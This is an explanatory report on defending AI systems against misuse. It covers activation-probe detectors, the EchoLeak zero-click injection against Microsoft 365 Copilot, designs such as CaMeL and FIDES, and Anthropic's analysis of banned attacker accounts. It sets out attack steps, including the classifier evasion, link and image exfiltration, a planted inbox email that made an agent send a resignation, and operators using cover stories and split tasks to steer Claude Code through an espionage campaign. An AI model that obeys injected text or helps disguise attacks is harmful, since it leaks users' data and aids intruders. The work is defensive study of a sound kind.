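If q is one in a million, the chance is 0.01% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 100,000 and 59% for 900,000. When the researchers switched an attention probe to using the maximum after training, it caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. They had set its threshold on short texts, so a higher threshold might have given a better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

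As a compromise, they selected for further tests a design that slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest result. If the average were unweighted, one stray token scoring 5 among zeros would give its window a score of only 0.5, while ten tokens in a row scoring 5 would still give a score of 5. Text elsewhere in the prompt no longer dilutes the score. Longer prompts still contain more windows, and so more chances of a false alarm, but it takes more than one odd token to cause one.

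Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The researchers kept two for comparison, and both used a form of maximum. The final one performed about as well as the sliding window.

| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
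|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe switched to maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

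Training on long texts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so engineers had to build a special system to move them in and out. That expense may be reasonable for a probe that a company trains once and runs on all its traffic, but it is much harder to justify for a search through thousands of designs.

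### Pairing the probe with a language model

Instead of using a probe, a developer can ask a language model whether each prompt is an attack. Kramár and colleagues compared the two methods using an error score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The sliding-window probe scored 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.2% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe did slightly worse than Flash and Pro but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

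Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity, twice the probe's rate. But the probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. When another Gemini model had rewritten the attacks to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

These differences make it worthwhile to use both. The system allows a prompt that scores below the probe's lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Flash. Anthropic's system gives a second check to every exchange its probe flags, however high the score. Google DeepMind's design skips that check for prompts above the upper threshold, which saves computation but means that nothing corrects the probe when a harmless prompt scores that high.

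The best combination had a lower error score than either part alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. The paper reports that a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most combinations, so the cost saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

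A probe on its own would raise too many false alarms for most purposes. In the earlier example of a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, a false alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 70,000 false alarms daily.

Google has since put probes for cyberattack misuse into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this work. All the error rates in the paper come from test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes are wrong. Google also protects Gemini's agents with measures that don't involve detection, such as fixed rules about which web addresses Gemini may open. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that the company uses these rules because "no detector catches every injection attempt".

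### Scores on unfamiliar datasets

Google DeepMind tested its probes on data that differed from the training data. Researchers more often pool several public datasets, train on most of the examples and test on the rest. Every dataset then appears in both the training and test sets, and a probe can score well by learning what each dataset looks like.

The usual measure in this research is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Researchers often call a difference of 0.01 one point. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how many alarms a particular detector would raise.

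In *When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026), Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, measured how much the usual train-test split overstates a probe's performance. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets covering jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless text. Fomin then trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, AUC fell from 0.996 on the usual split to 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

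A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may sound minor, but it can change a detector's usefulness completely. Suppose that the scores of harmless and malicious prompts follow two bell curves of the same width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Then, as Tsatsos explains:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.996 corresponds to a d of about 3.75, and an AUC of 0.912 to about 1.91. If the threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts, the detection rate is Φ(d − 2.33), or 92% for the first AUC and 34% for the second. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these percentages are only illustrative.

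The losses varied widely. Leaving one dataset out of the probe's training lowered accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1%, while leaving out another lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 96.7%. A probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in a held-out collection of prompt injections, but a probe on a small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught none. A company could therefore have learned little from an average score about how its own detector would do on a new kind of attack.

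One likely reason for the drop is that many datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. After Fomin merged two closely related collections, six of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A probe could learn that text formatted like an office email is harmless because all the office emails in its training data were. The datasets were easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time.

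Fomin does not claim that shortcuts fully explain the gap. The study identified 14 features that looked like shortcuts, but removing them changed AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The gap also persisted in datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers generalise better failed to close it.

Changing the model seems to hurt a probe's performance less than changing the data. Tsatsos trained probes on four open models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. On held-out prompt types from the training collection, AUC changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 points. On prompts from other sources, the same probes scored between 9 and 24 points lower even on their original models. A company that updates its model may be able to keep its probe, although the later versions tested were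 all direct descendants of the originals.

### Prompting the model to classify the input

A probe may do better on unfamiliar data if the model is told to classify the input. In October 2026, David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* tested this by adding an instruction after the user's message that tells the model to begin its response by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the addition and answers the original message as usual. The addition is only 29 tokens long, so it requires little extra computation.

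The researchers used 13 benchmarks and again held out whole datasets. Adding the instruction raised the probe's average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Google's open Gemma model and 0.6 on Qwen, where AUC was already close to its maximum. Results improved for 22 of the 27 combinations of model and malicious dataset. The instruction also helped most of the pooling designs from the Gemini study.

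Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well as naming the malicious and benign classes. Naming the real classes did help at a strict threshold, where the probe may flag only 1% of harmless prompts. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean made no difference on Llama but helped a little on Gemma. The request to classify seems to organise the model's activations in a way that carries over to new datasets, whatever the labels are.

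These gains are much smaller than the 8.0 to 16.5 points that probes lost in Fomin's earlier study, although the two studies used different models and benchmarks. They are also gains in ranking, so an operator still has to find a suitable threshold.

### What a fair test needs

Holding out whole datasets is necessary but not enough, because all of them can contain the same shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a shortcut in tests of probes that detect prompt injections in the material an agent reads. Anthropic uses probes of this kind in many of its products. The researchers built a crude detector from seven numbers, such as the length of the text and how far the conversation had progressed. It used neither the model's activations nor the words themselves, yet its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to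 that of real probes. In the benchmark, injections arrived at predictable moments and made the text longer.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same point in the same conversation without the injection. Across six models, the typical probe flagged 80% of these harmless cases and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding similar cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%, respectively. A fair test therefore needs harmless examples that match the attacks in everything except the attack itself, and a crude baseline to show whether the test is too easy.

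It also needs a threshold that the researchers fix in advance, and a count of the resulting alarms. At the default threshold, if one in a hundred tool outputs carried an attack, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs for a second check, and the retrained probe would send 74,000. When the researchers instead set the threshold to flag 1% of normal outputs from the applications used in training, the two probes sent about the same number of outputs for a second check, but the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the standard probe caught 79%. Most of that improvement came from a better method of fitting the probe rather than the new data.

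A threshold chosen on one dataset may be useless on another. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in a second collection. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on the traffic the detector will monitor, with the prompt lengths and formats that users send.

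A test can show whether the internal state is worth reading by including a detector that sees only the text. Tsatsos's probes beat a simple text classifier by 15 to 20 points of AUC on one collection, but by as little as 3 on the other. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors trained on a model's original activations with monitors trained on activations from an altered replay of the same conversation. The original activations gave a small but consistent advantage, at most 1.4 points over the best replay. For the two behaviours tested, giving in to a user's hint and obeying an injected instruction, running the conversation through the model again therefore recovered most of the useful information. The main advantage of a probe may be that it avoids the computation needed to process the conversation a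 second time.

Finally, a fair test must include adaptive attackers like those who defeated most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues evaluated. The studies by Fomin and by Kale and Vishwanath did not include such attackers, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

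## Hidden instructions in an email: the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, then the research department of the company Aim Security and now called Cato AI Labs, got past its classifier for prompt injections. They showed that an outsider could email an employee and later receive confidential company data, without the employee clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

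### How the email reached the model

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a search program looks for relevant passages in the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and the application adds those passages to the model's input. Only employees can question Copilot, but an outsider can get text into the model's input by emailing an employee, if the search program selects that text.

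The attacker does not know what the employee will ask. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reports that the researchers therefore wrote a long email covering many routine workplace subjects, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. They did not know how Copilot's search worked, but many such programs split long documents into passages and pick the ones closest in meaning to the question.

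Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model's input contained the employee's question, internal documents and the outsider's text. In that text, the outsider asked for the most sensitive information available and for a web address containing it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation causes the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent.

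### Why each safeguard failed

Microsoft's classifier should have kept the email away from the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Ravia adds that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce, which makes such classifiers hard to train.

Microsoft's next safeguard was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. A link can carry stolen data because whoever runs the website sees the full address that a visitor requests. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple formatting language with several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. At this stage the attack still needed the employee to click the link.

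An image removes the need for a click, because browsers fetch images automatically. Microsoft had guarded against this with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were. One of them, part of Teams, would fetch an outside address at anyone's request, so the browser could reach the attacker's server through it. The researchers had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation.

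Copilot can also cite the documents it used for an answer, which might have exposed the email. The researchers added a line asking the recipient not to refer to the email, and Copilot did not cite it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study based on public information, the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image.

Microsoft could close the gaps in the link filter and the list of approved sites once it knew about them. The classifier's failure is harder to fix, because the email resembled the requests employees receive all day.

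### Severity and repair

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft announced the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST rated it at 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might be able to alter some data, but NIST disagreed on both points. They agreed that the attack was easy to carry out over a network.

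Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also recorded no exploitation. Ravia reports Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected but does not explain how the company checked. Victims would have had little to notice, but Microsoft may have had useful records because the stolen data would have passed through its service.

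Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers ways to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. The second change restricts employees more, since they may well want help with a customer's email, but it does not depend on recognising an attack. Before the fix, as far as Ravia's team knew, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the theft.

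### Instructions and data in one stream

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) traces the problem to applications that combine the user's request with outside text in a single input. Developers train the model to follow instructions in ordinary language, so it may follow one in an email as if the user had typed it.

Databases have a related weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent separation. Reddy and Gujral point out that checks on structure, which help against SQL injection, do not work reliably on natural language.

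Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in an email, because employees sometimes need it to explain what a supplier wants them to do or to make changes a colleague has requested. A sentence such as "Please send me the latest project figures" could come from a manager or a thief. To tell the difference, a defender needs to know who wrote it, what the user asked the model to do and where the figures would go.

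### Detecting suspicious content

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Detectors are probabilistic. Microsoft's own detector, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it flags a text, the application has to block it or take some other defensive action. Security staff can also see the alert beside other warnings from the same organisation, which may help them spot an attack that no single alert would reveal.

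Microsoft's researchers have also built TaskTracker, which looks for signs of injection in a model's activations, much as the probes in the previous section do. To get better data, the company ran a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked an email assistant's defences, and it published over 370,000 of their prompts. This partly fills the gap that Ravia described, although contestants' prompts may differ from those of real attackers.

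The main advantage of detection is that the assistant can still do everything it did before with any text that passes. Developers can also add a detector to an existing product and retrain it when a new attack appears. But the detection rate is likely to fall when attackers adapt, as tests by Nasr and colleagues showed, and with EchoLeak a single missed email could have been enough to leak data.

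### Limiting what injected text can do

A developer can instead assume that some injections will get through and limit their effects. The mildest measure is to mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or converts it into a simple code that the model can read. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This is still a probabilistic defence, because the model may follow them anyway.

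Restricting the assistant's tools and data is more dependable. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the EchoLeak researchers had to get data out through an image. Their success also shows how easily designers can overlook such a route, since displaying an answer hardly seems like an action. Fixed rules guarantee only what they cover, and the link filter, which was also a fixed rule, failed because it did not cover every kind of link.

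Some systems ask the user to confirm important actions. In Outlook, for instance, Copilot can draft a message but the user has to send it. Confirmation would not have helped with EchoLeak unless Copilot had asked before loading an image. People who are asked too often also start to approve requests without reading them, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls confirmation fatigue.

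The most thorough approach keeps track of where every piece of data came from and prevents untrusted content from choosing an action. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and others published in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes the parts:

- A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. It never sees the emails or web pages.
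- A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's emails to be sent to a colleague, Julie. The planning model writes a program with three steps: fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to Julie. If one email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, it may cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary. But the quarantined model cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the planning model fixed the steps and the recipient before the quarantined model read the emails.

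The attacker can still corrupt the data. If the employee had asked Copilot to reply to whatever address the supplier gave, the quarantined model would have to find that address in the email, and an injection could supply a false one. The labels are meant to deal with this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks an email if it contains a confidential document and the recipient isn't allowed to read it, even when the recipient's address came from an injected email.

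Against EchoLeak, CaMeL would have depended more on its labels than on its plan. Some model has to read the retrieved passages to answer a question about company documents, and those passages included the outsider's email. A quarantined model could have written the same dangerous image address into its answer. CaMeL would have stopped the theft only if its designers had treated loading an outside image as sending data to a stranger and had written a rule against it.

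### The loss of usefulness

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a related system called FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the main model and checks the labels before each important action. They tested it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the AgentDojo tasks that CAISI also used. In these tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 20 against an agent that first discarded the tools it did not need, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with its rules on.

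FIDES also completed far fewer of the users' tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the share of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads during the task.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
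| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Across the four settings, FIDES's task completion rate averaged about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. Some of this gap came from GPT-4o's mistakes with an unfamiliar way of working. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

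Other tasks failed by design. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as make a payment, but the rules exist to stop untrusted text from triggering payments. A better model can't remove that conflict, because the user has asked for the behaviour that the attacker wants to exploit.

FIDES can reduce the conflict by revealing very little of the untrusted text to the main model. If a user asks for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the main model needs only a yes or no from a quarantined model that checks the email for a proposal. That answer leaves an attacker almost no room for instructions, though the attacker can still cause a false calendar entry. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their main tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

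*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It divided each AgentDojo setting among several agents, one of which assigned work to the others. CaMeL reduced the average share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

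The results behind the averages varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. In this test, then, CaMeL would make GPT-5.5 much less useful without making it more secure. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. The argument for CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on how an attack is worded.

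Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in a database can look elsewhere, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for the gap. More capable models seem to write programs that allow for more of these possibilities.

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the main test all exploited the same weakness in using several CaMeL agents together. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first agent's summary included the planted instruction, and the agent passed it on in a request to a second agent, which sends messages. The second agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the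 applicants' details to a stranger.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, after which no attack in the test succeeded. The change lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. Untrusted data can still influence the system by determining which of the program's planned branches the agent takes, and the interpreter sometimes fails to detect that a value depends on untrusted data.

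### Injection rates for agents and on the live web

Most agents have no such separation and rely on the model itself to resist injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian and colleagues, gives the attack success rate for each model in the 464-participant contest described in the first section. The rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest's 41 scenarios covered agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

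Even a 0.5% success rate is not very reassuring. An attacker would need only 139 independent attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, and sending 139 emails costs almost nothing.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) measured how often agents might encounter injections on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 archive, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and then reviewed the matches. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in the archive, and about 3,300 more through two search services for internet-connected machines.

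The archive figures amount to about one affected page in 124,000. At that rate, only about 1.5% of alarms from the detector in the first section's example would be real. The true share of affected pages is probably higher, since a search for known phrases would miss a message as carefully worded as the EchoLeak email.

Few of these injections resemble EchoLeak in purpose. Website owners had placed about 80% of the archived injections themselves. Roughly 4,000 in the whole collection were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common instruction was to return random numbers.

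About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments and technical headers. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models complied with the injections up to 8% of the time when the researchers supplied a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when they kept the page's structure, which shows the model where each piece of text came from. An agent that read only what a person would see could avoid many of these injections, but not one written into an ordinary paragraph.

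### Whether the problem can be eliminated

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that constantly reads untrusted text and can click and type in the user's accounts, so it can do a lot of damage if it follows malicious instructions in that text.

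OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. It trained a model to write injections, test them on a simulated copy of the agent and improve them using the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one test, this automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks it had found. The announcement gives no success rates before or after this training, so it is difficult to tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to give it narrow instructions.

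Microsoft calls the risk inherent in modern language models, but it puts more emphasis on deterministic limits. The two companies' positions are compatible. A designer can guarantee that an email will never trigger a payment, though the assistant then can't pay bills from emails, but nobody can guarantee that a model summarising an email will never treat a false statement in it as true.

Microsoft advises developers to assume that injections are inevitable and to build systems that contain them. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in Copilot through which an unauthorised attacker could obtain information over a network (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). Microsoft classed it as command injection, a category that also includes attacks on conventional software.

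## Finding attackers among users: Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Some attackers use AI systems through their own accounts and split their work into requests that look harmless. To catch them, AI companies employ investigators who review an account's whole history.

Counting flags by account can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose a detector flags 5% of an attacker's messages and 0.5% of an ordinary user's. One flag means little when attackers are rare, but over 200 messages the attacker collects ten flags on average and the ordinary user collects one. If each message has the same chance p of a flag, independently of the others, then for an account with n messages:

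chance of at least k flags = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j messages out of n. A company that reviews every account with six or more flags would catch 94% of these attackers and review only 0.06% of ordinary users.

Real messages are not independent. A consultant who tests clients' networks may set off the detector as often as a criminal, so counting flags will not tell them apart. Attackers can also keep each account's history short. In a campaign that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, Russian-speaking attackers opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single session of small improvements, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. To see the whole project, an investigator has to work out which accounts belong together.

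### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the stages of the company's work as detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting, strengthening and sharing. Many cases start with an automated flag, but some start with a tip. For example, Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after outside researchers contacted the company.

Investigators then look for related activity. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of suspicious accounts on the social network X, one of which had posted text from ChatGPT. Accounts from both groups had shared the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. The accounts that shared it were all new and had few or no followers, so OpenAI concluded that they probably belonged to one operation. OpenAI also found images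 that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but considered this too little evidence to prove a connection.

Attackers often reveal a lot to the model that a social network, which normally sees only the finished posts, would miss. OpenAI describes a separate Chinese campaign whose operators had ChatGPT edit internal work reports about their aims and how they planned to avoid Facebook's detection systems. In a Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

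Investigators attribute an operation to a known group by comparing the account with evidence from elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) linked a set of accounts to Chinese espionage partly because someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address used to register one of them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals through a Telegram channel where the users had posted evidence of their work.

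Banning an account doesn't necessarily stop the people behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

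Companies therefore also use what they learn to build new detectors, and share evidence with governments and each other. Sharing matters because attackers use several models. One Chinese-linked espionage group used a tool that let it switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said a company sees "just a glimpse" of such a group, as quoted in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

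### What the 832 accounts did

Published cases tend to be unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK lists 14 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as getting into a network, and under each tactic the techniques for achieving it, such as sending a phishing email.

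The matching produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two thirds developed malware, and a similar share disguised code or files so that security software would not recognise them. Far fewer used it inside a victim's network. For example, 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from the first computer an attacker controls to others on the same network.

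### The risk score

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers the user's intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection and links to known attackers. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tools.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could help with the harm requested and how easily the user could automate the work. Coding agents and direct programming access score highest.
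- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

Security teams traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent has built working malware but has not yet used it, and scores 30, 25 and 0. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 55. Guru and colleagues chose addition to notice such a user before anyone was harmed. The disadvantage is that very different users can get the same total. An inexperienced user who created a dangerous program by accident might also score 55, with 0, 35 and 20. The total measures how much attention a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

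The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well. Technical skill was a weak predictor. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, which means it could account for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score and could account for about 7%.

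The result for lateral movement is of limited use for detection. At least a third of the 832 accounts, or about 280, had a medium or higher risk rating, and at most 54 of those used lateral movement. A detector that looked only for lateral movement would therefore miss at least four fifths of the accounts with these ratings. The higher average risk score for accounts that used lateral movement is also partly due to the scoring method, since anyone judging possible consequences will give a higher score to a user already moving through a victim's network than to one still writing malware.

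The study found that accounts using only the chat service, only direct programming access or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, even though the score gives extra points for the last two. Either those points make little difference or the chat users scored higher on something else.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

One group scored the full 100 points. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group, which the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

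The operators built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security-testing programs. The system divided each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also said they worked for security companies and were testing clients' defences.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
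|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets and supplied the cover story |
| Getting in | Mapped systems, found a weakness, then wrote and tested an attack (1 to 4 hours in one example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested which systems they opened | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems |
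| Taking data | Searched a database and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours in one example) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but people still made the most important decisions. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

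The cover story worked long enough for the campaign to start. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack, in mid-September 2025, because the activity was sustained, but it does not say which detector flagged it. The records contained several signs that were visible only across multiple messages. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is faster than any person could type. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files instead of explaining something to a person.

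To identify an attacker, an investigator has to consider what an agent is doing and to whom, as well as how fast it works, because any busy coding agent works faster than a person. Anthropic's staff spent ten days mapping the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them and notified victims and the authorities.

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more. The number of techniques doesn't capture most of what made the group dangerous, because it reflects only whether an account used each technique. Asking for a script to scan one network counts the same as having agents scan thirty organisations at once. The count also doesn't measure how quickly the steps follow one another or whether a person or an agent chooses the next one.

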